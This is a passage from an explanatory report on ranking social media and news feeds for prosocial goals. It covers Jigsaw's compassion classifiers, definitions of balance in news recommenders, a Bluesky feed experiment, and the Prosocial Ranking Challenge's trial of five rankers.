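The experiment shows that a ranker won't necessarily produce the outcome it is named after, and that a company has to measure agreement and accuracy separately. It also gives a reason not to judge a feed's accuracy by asking its readers. Participants who saw the personalized engagement feed gave it the most upvotes and rated its posts the most insightful, but they ended up with less accurate beliefs and less consensus than participants under any other ranking rule.

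## Compassion as scored by Jigsaw's classifiers

Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google, used a classifier to score how compassionate a comment is. A classifier needs human judgements only during development and can then score any new comment immediately, whereas Community Notes needs volunteers to rate every note.

### From toxicity to compassion

In 2017 Jigsaw launched Perspective, a tool that helps publishers find toxic comments, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable ones that are likely to drive people out of a discussion. The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia were testing it at the time, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). A toxicity score lets a publisher push bad comments down, but it doesn't pick out good ones, since a comment that just says "first" isn't toxic either.

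In April 2024 Jigsaw announced experimental scores for "bridging attributes", which include compassion, curiosity, reasoning, respect and personal stories. The scores measure bridging by a comment's style rather than by agreement between opponents. According to a TIME report quoted by beSpacific, platforms could rank comments by compassion instead of likes. Large language models had made this practical, because they can detect complex qualities of writing without the millions of labelled examples that older systems needed.

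### How the classifier learned compassion

*Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock et al., 2024) describes how Jigsaw and the research firm SIFT collected labels for compassion and five other attributes. A comment counted as compassionate if it "identifies with or shows concern, compassion, or support for the feelings/emotions of others". The definition itself uses the word "compassion", which Jigsaw replaced with "empathy" in the version it later published. In one of the team's examples, a commenter promises someone that people there will do everything they can to look after them.

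Seven American raters labelled 11,973 comments that readers had left on news sites between 2015 and 2017. Compassionate comments are rare, so the research team first used an existing model to find comments likely to show one of the attributes. The raters debated the definitions during training and met weekly to discuss hard cases. The research team told them to consider what the commenter felt and intended, as well as their own reaction.

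The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha for compassion was 0.442, compared with 0.217 for crowd workers who had labelled an earlier set of comments without discussion. Discussion probably helped, but it may not explain the whole gain because the two groups labelled different comments. Curiosity reached 0.625, perhaps because a question is easier to spot. Compassion is harder to define, since a rater may take it to mean understanding someone's thoughts or sharing their feelings.

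Agreement among these raters is also weak evidence that they were right. All seven lived around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Six described themselves as liberal, and the seventh preferred not to say. They saw each comment without the surrounding comments, which makes a phrase like "you poor thing" hard to interpret.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw then fine-tuned part of PaLM 2, a Google language model, on these labels and on others for comments from Reddit, Wikipedia and The New York Times. An earlier set of these classifiers was trained on the share of raters who saw the attribute in a comment, so a comment was labeled 0.6 if six out of ten raters saw it. The score therefore estimates how likely a reader is to notice compassion, not how much compassion there is, and a routine "so sorry for your loss" can score higher than a deeply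 kind comment whose kindness half the raters missed.

On test data, the compassion classifier had an AUC of 0.91. This means that if someone picks at random one comment that raters labelled compassionate and one that they didn't, the classifier gives the first a higher score 91% of the time. That is good, but the classifier still makes many errors when compassionate comments are rare. Suppose raters would label 20 of 1,000 comments compassionate. A cutoff low enough to catch 16 of them might also let through about 150 of the others. A ranker that shows only the ten highest-scoring comments would probably do better.

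Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to improvements in AI that have reduced demand for a separate tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests after February and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), researchers' dependence on the service turned one company's definition of a contested concept into a standard measure, and results were hard to reproduce because Jigsaw updated the models without version numbers. The 11,973 labelled comments are still public, so others can train a successor, though it would reflect the raters' idea of compassion.

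### Wording, attitude, response and benefit

"Compassion" could refer to the attitude of a post's author, the feelings the post evokes in readers, its wording, or its benefit to the people it discusses. The four invented posts below, from the town arguing about its main street, show how these can differ.

| Post | Wording | Author's attitude | Reader's response | Effect on the people discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
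| "I do feel for our older residents. Change must be so frightening when you can't keep up." | Warm | Contempt | Pity or irritation | Others take them less seriously |
| "My mother stood in the rain for fifty minutes because you moved her bus stop. Shame on you." | Angry | Compassion for the mother | Sympathy | The council may move the stop back |
| "During the works, the number 12 stops at the library. Ring the town hall for a free lift." | Neutral | Unclear | Little feeling | People get home |
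| "Poor Mrs Bell, alone since the funeral and too upset to lock her door at number 9." | Warm | Compassion | Sympathy | Burglars learn about the door |

By Jigsaw's definition, the first and last posts should score high. A careful rater might see the concern in the daughter's post, but most of it is an accusation. A ranker that relied on the score could easily put a politely contemptuous post above her testimony, and the bus notice below both.

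Simpler classifiers have already failed to detect contempt expressed without rude words. *OATH-Frames* (2024) examined about 4,100 expert-labelled posts on homelessness and found that toxicity and sentiment scores missed harmful generalisations about homeless people. A compassion classifier might do better, since a post without insults doesn't necessarily show concern, but the first post in the table also imitates concern.

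A single score also doesn't show who receives the compassion. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) examines a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and it uses a language model to score empathy only towards the person who asked. If a commenter is angry with that person but kind about their sister, the kindness doesn't raise the score. Jigsaw's definition refers only to "others", so sympathy for the mother counts the same as sympathy for the councillors.

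Psychologists often define compassion as a feeling. One definition quoted in *Working Paper 4 on Compassion* describes it as a feeling that arises when someone witnesses another's suffering and that motivates them to help. On that view, wording is only evidence of compassion. To find out how good the evidence is, researchers would have to compare the scores with separate measures of the writers' compassion. *Characterizing Empathy and Compassion Using Computational Linguistic Analysis* (Yaden, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison between people's empathy and compassion and their language. To measure benefit, researchers would have to find out what happened to the mother.

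### Reranking news comments

Before announcing the scores, Jigsaw's researchers tested whether three classifiers for qualities related to compassion could improve a comment section. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) leaves out compassion because other classifiers were more accurate at the time, so its results cover only the related qualities.

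They showed 460 American news readers a mock-up of two comment sections from The New York Times, one on a list of restaurants and the other on a political opinion piece. A control group saw ten comments in the order the newspaper displayed them. Each of the other groups saw the ten comments that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. (Constructiveness has the same definition as the attribute Jigsaw later called reasoning.) The table shows average ratings for the political piece.

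| | Newspaper's order | Constructiveness | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer would get hostile replies (1–5) | 4.53 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Others would treat me with respect (1–4) | 1.75 | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| Informative (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.69 | 2.65 |
| Trustworthy (1–4) | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.33 |
| Interesting (1–4) | 2.21 | 2.63 | 2.59 |

All the improvements were statistically significant except the gain in respect from ranking by constructiveness. Participants still thought a newcomer would probably get hostile replies. Personal stories made no significant difference on politics, where some readers saw them as bias, but they made the restaurant comments more informative. Curiosity was less useful in the restaurant comments because people wanted recommendations rather than questions. None of the rankings made people significantly more likely than the control group to say they would return.

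This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each result depends on ten particular comments, which participants looked at for only a minute or two and couldn't reply to. The constructive comments were also unusually long, which some readers found exhausting. Testing a ranking by length alone would have helped show whether the improvement came from constructiveness or just from the effort put into writing the comments.

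### Testing the scores on different groups

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) applied the compassion score to chatbot answers from 7,960 English conversations between 21 language models and 1,394 people from 74 countries. A compassion score ten percentage points higher was associated with a rating about 2% higher. A combined score for reasoning and nuance predicted ratings about seven times as strongly. The preference for compassion was fairly consistent across age, gender and ethnicity, though the researchers compared only broad groups, such as white and non-white users.

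These results show that people mildly prefer answers with high scores, but the scores may not be equally accurate for everyone's writing. Jigsaw's accuracy figure of 0.91 covers all the test comments together, and there seems to be no published test of the compassion score across dialects or languages.

Past errors in toxicity scoring suggest that such tests matter. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that Perspective wrongly flagged comments that mentioned race, religion or gender, because most training comments with such words were labeled toxic. Research cited in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that civility classifiers disproportionately flag African-American English and people's accounts of encountering racism. A compassion classifier could make the opposite mistake and miss concern expressed in a way of speaking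 that its raters didn't know.

Readers also disagree about which comments are toxic, so no single score can match everyone's judgement. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Tuning a classifier to each person's judgements improved its accuracy by 86% on average.

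### What it costs to hide hostility

If hostile posts hold people's attention, a platform has a financial reason to keep them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán, McCrosky and Stalinski tested this with 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube in the summer of 2022, in an experiment one of them describes in ProMarket. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group, which hardly changed the mix of topics.

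People whose extension hid toxic content spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day. They also saw and clicked on fewer ads. Across the three platforms, an engagement index fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with the largest effect on Facebook and the smallest on YouTube.

The filter was broad. It hid anything that scored 0.2 or more for toxicity, which roughly means that two in ten people would call it toxic, so most readers might not have objected to some of what it hid. A platform that hid only the worst posts would probably lose less attention. Users also moved some of their time to other sites, such as Reddit, so a company that acts alone loses some attention to its competitors. That loss might shrink if they all did the same.

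The lost time doesn't necessarily mean users were worse off. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. But the effect on their welfare, measured by how much money they wanted for reading similar posts later, was mixed, and some toxic posts lowered it. In the main experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic posts themselves. Hiding toxic posts from everyone might therefore reduce the number people write.

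### Whether ranking by tone silences justified anger

Compassion is attractive as a target mainly because hardly anyone is against it. The Global Compassion Coalition's *What is Compassion* (2026) calls it a central moral ideal across societies and traces it to the care that young mammals need to survive. The claim is plausible, though the Coalition promotes compassion and so isn't neutral. A company that ranked by a shared ideal might also avoid some of the accusations of bias that Facebook faced over fact-checking.

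However, people who agree that compassion is good may disagree about who should get it. One side of the town's dispute is worried about an elderly woman's bus, and the other about children crossing the road. They may also disagree about how compassion should sound. The people who stand to lose most from a decision are often the angriest about it, so a ranker that rewards a gentle tone favours those with less at stake.

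Jigsaw's negative attributes strengthen this objection. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues define moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration at people who violate ethical standards, which also describes justified anger. Their examples of the negative attributes include a comment about people in need, which rudely attacks politicians for closing social housing and hitting "the most vulnerable the hardest".

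One reply is to reward compassion without penalising anger. Suppose the daughter's post starts with a score of 0.5, the bus notice with 0.4 and a sympathetic post with 0.3. Adding 0.4 for compassion lifts the sympathetic post to 0.7, and the daughter's post drops to second. It still ranks above the bus notice, because the reward doesn't change its position relative to other posts that aren't compassionate. If the ranker also subtracts 0.2 for outrage, her post falls to 0.3 and ranks last. Rewarding personal stories as well would help her post, since it tells one.

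Stray, Baker and colleagues, whose trial ranked live feeds with and without such penalties, reply that they aim to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions* offers a way to pursue that aim.

That 2025 paper predicts which posts can withstand toxic replies, and finds that these are not the same as posts with low toxicity. Some are highly controversial political posts. A ranker could favour posts that withstand toxic replies and keep the argument visible. But these posts tend to express thanks and hedge their claims, so polite posts would still have an advantage.

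Revel and colleagues propose protecting readers' viewpoints directly. If a site has n users and shows k comments, any group of at least n/k users who all approve of some comment should have at least one member who approves of a comment on display. The ranker picks the highest-scoring set of comments that meets this condition. Suppose six residents will see three comments, so any two who approve of the same comment count as a group. Four of them approve of three warm comments, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for compassion. The other two approve only of the daughter's post, which scores 0.1. Ranking by compassion alone would show only the three warm comments, none of which those two approve of. The rule replaces the third warm comment with the daughter's post, and the total score falls from 2.4 to 1.8.

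Revel and colleagues show that the loss is typically negligible when opinions fall into a few clusters. In their test on comments about campus protests, the rule improved representation without reducing the other measures of quality. But the rule is better at protecting viewpoints than angry expressions of them. If the same two residents also approved of a milder comment about the bus stop, a ranker maximising compassion would show that comment instead of the daughter's post.

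## Balance in news recommenders and on Bluesky

Revel and colleagues' rule balances a list of comments by giving every large enough group of readers a comment it approves of. Regulators, newsrooms and political theorists have had other ideas of balance, which lead to different front pages.

### Four ways to fill ten places

Suppose a local news app has ten places for articles about closing the town's main street to cars. A poll shows 70% of residents in favour and 30% against. An editor who wants balance could mean any of these:

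- Equal space for each side gives five articles to supporters and five to opponents.
- Space in proportion to support gives them seven and three.
- Space in proportion to evidence depends on the claim. If nine in ten studies of similar closures found that shops lost no trade, articles predicting ruin would get about one place in ten.
- Variety for its own sake ignores the sides and looks for ten articles that differ from one another.

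Giving each side equal space keeps a majority view from taking up nearly all of it, but somebody has to decide what the sides are, and residents who want the street closed only at weekends may get no space. Giving views space in proportion to their support tends to keep popular views popular, since people partly form their opinions from what they read. Evidence can settle whether shops lose trade, but not whether a quiet street is worth a longer walk to the bus. Variety is the easiest of the four to compute, though ten different articles might all favour the closure.

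From 1949 to 1987 the U.S. Federal Communications Commission's fairness doctrine required broadcast stations to cover controversial public issues and to air contrasting views on them. It left stations much discretion and did not require equal time. The commission abandoned the doctrine partly because it had concluded that the rule made stations avoid controversy altogether.

Climate coverage is the standard example of how giving two views equal space can mislead readers. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural causes explained it, which critics call false balance because climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first view. The reporters were following a professional norm that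 works tolerably well for disputes about values, but they applied it to a question of fact.

### What different kinds of democracy need from the news

Computer scientists have usually measured diversity as variety, for example by the average difference between items in a list. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) contrasts this with normative diversity, which defines what a list should contain by what news is supposed to do for a democracy.

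The answer depends on the theory of democracy. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, sets out a typology of "democratic recommenders" on this basis. Research in this tradition commonly uses four models:

| Model | What the recommender should do | Space for viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Help people follow their own interests | Whatever each reader prefers |
| Participatory | Give everyone the common knowledge they need to take part | Roughly as in society |
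| Deliberative | Help people weigh one another's arguments | Equal, in a calm tone |
| Critical | Challenge those who hold power | Extra for marginalised groups |

Three of the models require incompatible kinds of balance, while the liberal model is close to serving user preference. A respectable argument for the liberal model is Helberger's point that personalised news answers an old liberal complaint that the media patronise their audience. Its weakness is that people who read only what interests them may have little in common to discuss.

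*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that the research leans too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories, which focus on how people can resolve disagreements rationally. It proposes adding agonism, the view that political conflict is permanent and that democracy should give it a legitimate outlet. An agonist would probably put the daughter's angry post about the bus stop on the front page, while a strict deliberative recommender would look for a calmer post making the same point.

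### Measuring distance from a reference

*Recommenders with a mission* proposed five metrics for comparing recommenders against such goals. According to *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025), these ignored the order of the items and did not share a common form, and a later framework called RADio fixed both problems. RADio treats each metric as the distance between two distributions:

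- Calibration compares a reader's list with that reader's own interests.
- Fragmentation compares different readers' lists with one another.
- Representation compares the viewpoints in a list with those in a reference, such as everything the newspaper has published.
- Activation compares how emotionally charged the list is with how charged the available articles are.
- Alternative voices looks at whether a list includes people outside the majority. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) uses the name for something else, the difference between a list and what the reader has read before.

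Take representation, and suppose the app's list has seven articles for the closure and three against. A standard measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

P is the list's split between the sides, Q is the reference split, and H is entropy, which for two sides is 1 at an even split and 0 when one side has everything. The result is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The table's last two rows account for rank by weighting the top article by 1, the second by 1/2, the third by 1/3 and so on.

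| The same ten articles | Distance from 50/50 | Distance from 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring order | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Three opponents at the bottom | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Three opponents at the top | 0.01 | 0.08 |

With the opponents' articles at the top, the list is almost perfectly balanced by the 50/50 standard, because three prominent articles offset seven less prominent ones. By the 70/30 standard, the same order is the worst in the table. The calculation gives no reason to prefer either standard. An editor who picks 50/50 sides with the deliberative model, and one who picks the 70/30 poll result sides with the participatory model, even if they don't know about these models.

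*Democratizing News Recommenders* warns that RADio scores are neither good nor bad in themselves. For example, *D-RDW* (2025) tests a recommender on a Danish newspaper's articles, which mention some political parties much more than others. The researchers therefore treat a large distance from the newspaper's coverage as success, but an editor who trusted that coverage would read the same score as failure.

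### Steering a newspaper's recommender

A newspaper that wants a particular mix needs a way to move an existing recommender towards it. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, offer a method that avoids retraining the model. It multiplies the predicted probability that a reader will choose an article by a correction for the article's category:

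new probability ∝ old probability × (target share ÷ current share)

The current share is the category's share of the model's predictions across all readers. Suppose crime has 30% and the editors want 18%, while opinion has 1% and they want 3%. The method multiplies every crime article's probability by 0.6 and every opinion article's by 3. For a keen crime reader, a murder trial might fall from 0.10 to 0.06 and a column rise from 0.01 to 0.03, so the trial stays ahead. For someone less keen, the trial might fall from 0.04 to 0.024 and the column rise from 0.02 to 0.06, so the column moves ahead. The method then rescales each reader's probabilities to add up to 1. A setting called λ blends the new probabilities with the old ones, from 0 for no change to 1 for the full correction.

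Kruse and colleagues, two of whom work for the owner of the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, tested the method on the tabloid's records of more than a million readers, using two targets. The "editorial" target matched the mix of categories among the articles available for recommendation, on the theory that editors had chosen those articles. The other target gave every category an equal share, so music got as much space as news. The table shows how far the ten recommended articles were from each target for the average reader, with each method at its best setting. The table uses a different measure of distance, which can exceed 1.

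| | Editorial target | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.80 | 4.87 |
| New method, showing the highest-scoring articles | 3.42 | 3.16 |
| CaliRec, an older method | 0.50 | 0.03 |

CaliRec does much better here because it fits each reader's list to the target, while the new method aims for the right mix across all readers combined. When the researchers pooled everyone's lists, the new method came closer than CaliRec to the editorial target, but it did not come closer to equal shares. The difference between the two aims affects what a newspaper can honestly call balanced. If half its readers got only sport and half only politics, the two topics would have equal shares overall, but no reader would see a mixture.

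The choice of target also affected how well both methods predicted what people would click. Moving towards the editorial mix slightly improved the predictions, while moving towards equal shares generally made them worse. Since the test used old records, it can't show how readers would respond to the new lists. The categories are also subjects rather than viewpoints, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the politics pages were fair.

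### A feed that turns down the loudest accounts

On a social network nobody commissions the articles, and a few people write a large share of the posts. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, tried to correct for this on Bluesky. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used the network and randomly assigned each of them one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

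- The chronological feed put the newest posts first.
- The engagement-based feed favoured posts that resembled ones the person had engaged with before and that were popular on Bluesky.
- The "diversified extremity" feed started from the same predictions but reordered the political posts. It lowered toxic posts and posts by anyone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and it raised constructive posts. Jigsaw's classifiers supplied the scores for toxicity and constructiveness.

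The adjustment could be mild. In a pilot, the researchers multiplied the natural logarithm of a post's likes by a number ranging from 0.965 for a wholly toxic post to 1.02 for a wholly constructive one. A wholly toxic post therefore needed about 1,480 likes to tie with a wholly constructive one that had 1,000.

The team first planned to balance the parties by taking at least a quarter of the feed's political posts from the other side. The study's published peer reviews show that referees questioned whether a feed with a fixed quota was representative of anything. The researchers dropped the quota and replied that they wanted the feed to represent the people who use the platform rather than the posts on it, since prolific accounts still dominate a feed that represents posts. They also argued that a quota suits only platforms with enough posts from both sides, and Bluesky leans heavily to the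 left. When a referee objected that "representative" was still too strong a claim, they changed the feed's name.

This adds a fifth meaning of balance, in which each person, rather than each side, gets a fair share of attention. It is attractive because nobody has to define the sides or measure their support. But a feed can be balanced between loud and quiet people and still contain hardly any conservatives. This kind of balance also doesn't take into account whether both parties approve of a post, which is another possible signal.

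In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady said the team was "not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself". That is hard to reconcile with the feed's design, because penalising toxic political posts is a decision about content, even if limiting frequent posters is not. Because the feed did both at once, the experiment can't show how much of its effect came from giving people more equal voices and how much from filtering out hostility.

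### What the three feeds showed people

The engagement-based feed made Bluesky look angrier and more political than it was. After the election, the feed contained 57.3% more political posts than the chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight, and about 79% more moral outrage, according to a summary of the study on Fabio Giglietto's website. Posts from accounts that people didn't follow were consistently more toxic than posts from accounts they did. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from accounts they didn't follow were toxic, compared with 10.0% from accounts they followed.

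The team combined posts about social groups, moral posts and emotional posts into one index. After the election, the engagement-based feed had 23.1% more of this material than the chronological feed. The diversified feed had 6–7% less than the engagement-based one, which would still leave it about 15% above the chronological feed. It also reduced toxicity, outrage and political content. The chronological feed still came closest to the platform's actual mix of posts, so it would be the better choice for anyone who wants a feed to reflect what people post.

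One of these measures, the classifier for posts about social groups, agreed with human coders only 62% of the time, so after the study the team replaced it with a language model that agreed 80% of the time. The 80% figure may be too high, because the model's instructions included examples from the same set of coded posts.

The diversified feed was designed to promote constructive posts, but it showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement-based feed. The researchers found two likely reasons. First, the engagement-based feed promoted moral outrage, and about a tenth of the posts that the classifier labeled constructive also expressed it, typically by adding a sentence of condemnation to a reasoned case. Second, frequent posters wrote both more constructively and more toxically than other people on average, so ranking their posts lower removed some of the best political argument along with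 the worst.

### Accuracy, enjoyment and animosity

The study's main theory was that a distorted feed distorts people's idea of what others think. The results were mixed. Participants with the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic posts on Bluesky by roughly 33 percentage points. Before the election, those with the engagement-based feed overestimated it by about 4 points less, even though their feed was more toxic. The diversified feed did no better than the engagement-based one on this measure.

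Participants with the engagement-based feed also underestimated how acceptable others found toxic political posts. Their estimates were about 5 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than those of participants with the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* quotes Brady as saying the reverse, that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, but the study's tables and his interview with Kellogg Insight support the finding given here. Brady suggests that toxic posts draw visible objections, which lead people to think their network disapproves.

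Compared with the engagement-based feed, the diversified feed raised the estimate by 3.4 points before the election, making it more accurate. After the election the difference was similar but no longer statistically significant. It is debatable whether this is an improvement. Participants learned that others minded toxic posts less than they had thought, but they also judged such posts about 4 points more acceptable themselves. If people hold back because they expect disapproval, knowing the norm more accurately could make them ruder. Truth and civility may conflict here, and the study doesn't show which effect matters more.

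After the election, users of the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did, although they rated the posts themselves as slightly less enjoyable. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the diversified feed did not lose people through boredom. Weekly logins did not differ between the feeds, but this is weak evidence because the study's instructions required everyone to log in twice a day. Facebook's trial of demoting posts that were "bad for the world", in which people opened the app less often, remains a better test of what a company might lose.

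In the survey's main questions about partisan animosity, participants rated how warmly they thought each party's supporters felt about the other party. After the election, the engagement-based feed increased the dislike they perceived among the opposing party's supporters by about 4.5 points and among their own party's by about 3.5. The diversified feed did not significantly change these perceptions. Participants' own hostility to the other party, measured on a nine-question scale, did not change significantly. Their positions on six issues, including abortion and gun control, became neither more nor less extreme, with differences generally within a point on a 100-point scale.

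Northwestern University reports that the engagement-based feed also did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. But for most kinds of content, the data could rule out only falls of about 50–70% or rises of about 100–175%, so the study could have missed a sizeable change. Only 13.6% of participants engaged with any toxic posts, and 5% of all participants accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. A small group therefore has an outsized influence on what a ranker learns, as with Facebook's hyperactive users.

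## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a trial of five rankers

The less extreme feed that Brady and colleagues tested on Bluesky did not change people's own hostility to the other party. Other researchers have designed rankers mainly to reduce that hostility. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which followed a smaller project at Stanford, compared five such rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 American presidential election.

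### From a survey scale to a ranking objective

The Stanford objective began as a way to measure people's attitudes rather than posts. In an earlier contest, more than 400 researchers proposed ways to reduce partisan hostility, and the organisers tested 25 of the proposals, according to Tech Policy Press' *Challenge Yields Experimental Interventions to Strengthen U.S. Democracy*. They looked for changes in eight attitudes they considered a threat to democracy: dislike of the other party's supporters, reluctance to have contact with them, distrust of people in general, doubt about facts that favour the other party, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and partisan violence.

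Stanford HAI's *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values* (2024) describes how a team wrote three criteria for each of these attitudes and rated posts by how many they met. 1,380 people each read one version of a 60-post feed. Those whose version demoted or replaced the worst posts showed less partisan animosity than those who saw an engagement-based version. Another version, which put warnings on the posts, raised worries about free speech among conservatives. GPT-4, a language model given the written instructions, produced ratings close to the team's own, so software could rate posts in live feeds.

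Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X in the summer of 2024. (*Science* published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.) A browser extension intercepted each batch of posts in the For You feed. One model picked out the political posts, and a language model judged which of the eight attitudes each of them expressed. If a post expressed at least four, the extension moved it down the feed:

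places moved = position × number of attitudes × 10

A post in third place that expressed five attitudes would drop 150 places. The rule didn't delete posts, but the median participant saw 94 posts a day, so many of the demoted ones went unseen. Participants saw 91% fewer such posts than a control group did. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same politics.

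In all, 1,256 people completed the ten days, the first three of which served as a baseline. They rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts warmed these feelings by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more cooled them by 2.5. Both 95% confidence intervals nearly reach zero (0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first). The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

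The first version of the paper found no significant effect on engagement. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, people with the calmer feed spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. A company that adopted this ranker should therefore expect users to spend somewhat less time on its platform.

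The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith quotes the political scientists Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn that a result from one platform may not hold on another, or on the same platform a few years later. The next trial was longer and covered three platforms.

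### Five rankers and what they aimed at

The organisers, based at the University of California, Berkeley, invited anyone to submit a ranker. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they offered $60,000 in prizes and appointed academics as judges. Entries needed a plausible theory of how they would change conflict, well-being or knowledge, and an effect large enough to detect. They also had to be "desirable", meaning the proposed change "seems like a good idea". Stray and colleagues, who ran the trial, tested three winning designs and added two rankers based on Jigsaw's classifiers. Jigsaw partly funded those two.

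Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts in a feed to the researchers' server. The server reordered, replaced or added posts, depending on the ranker, and left advertisements where they were.

| Ranker | What it changed | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments by Jigsaw's scores for compassion and five other qualities | Compassion |
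| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted scores for insults, outrage and other hostile qualities | Civility |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Surprise |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that both parties would probably value | Cross-party approval |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of what a person saw | Factual news |

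The first ranker is only loosely a test of compassion, which counted for a sixth of the score. The other five-sixths came from reasoning, personal stories, respect, curiosity and affinity, meaning shared interests or outlook. The second ranker used

score = average of the six qualities − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The toxicity term averages four scores, including one for insults. The persuasion term averages fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Moral outrage therefore has a weight of 1/18, compared with 1/6 for a personal story. Suppose the daughter's angry post about her mother's bus stop scores 0.9 for both personal story and moral outrage. The story adds 0.15 to the total and the outrage subtracts 0.05. If the post also scored 0.9 for insult and for toxicity, it would lose another 0.225. The formula penalizes abuse more than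 anger, which partly answers the worry that such rankers silence justified complaints. But Stray and colleagues found that outrage, scapegoating and alienation scores tend to rise together, and if all three were 0.9, they would cancel out the 0.15 from the story.

The team dropped Jigsaw's nuance score because it mostly reflected comment length. It also dropped the profanity score because it flagged too many constructive posts.

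Diverse Approval is a form of bridging that relies on predicted agreement between opponents. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, and a post needed at least 3 for both. The team didn't systematically check these ratings, so the ranker may have reflected the model's predictions rather than what partisans actually like. CNetS, a research group at Indiana University, reached the final with a design that would have used the range of political views among people who had engaged with a post. That is closer to how Community Notes works.

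Challenging Stereotypes looked for posts such as one in which a conservative defends abortion rights, or one reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also favoured posts that the user would probably disagree with if they came from sources the user usually agreed with. Add News gave half its weight to moderate outlets and a quarter each to left- and right-leaning ones, then chose posts on topics similar to those the user had been seeing.

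### Slightly less hostility and a slightly worse experience

The main analysis combined all five rankers and compared them with a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. The rankers reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (SD), which was statistically significant at the 5% level. The index combines two gaps, one in how warmly people feel towards each party's voters and one in how comfortable they are having friends from each party. The gap in warmth, measured on a feeling thermometer, shrank by 1.5 degrees, compared with an average gap of about 40 degrees. That change was significant only at the 10% level.

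Stray and colleagues describe the result as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the earlier experiment measured only feelings towards the other party. In the larger trial, about half the change in the index came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, so the comparable figure is probably well below 1.5.

The rankers also raised trust in people in general by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other party's support for violence.

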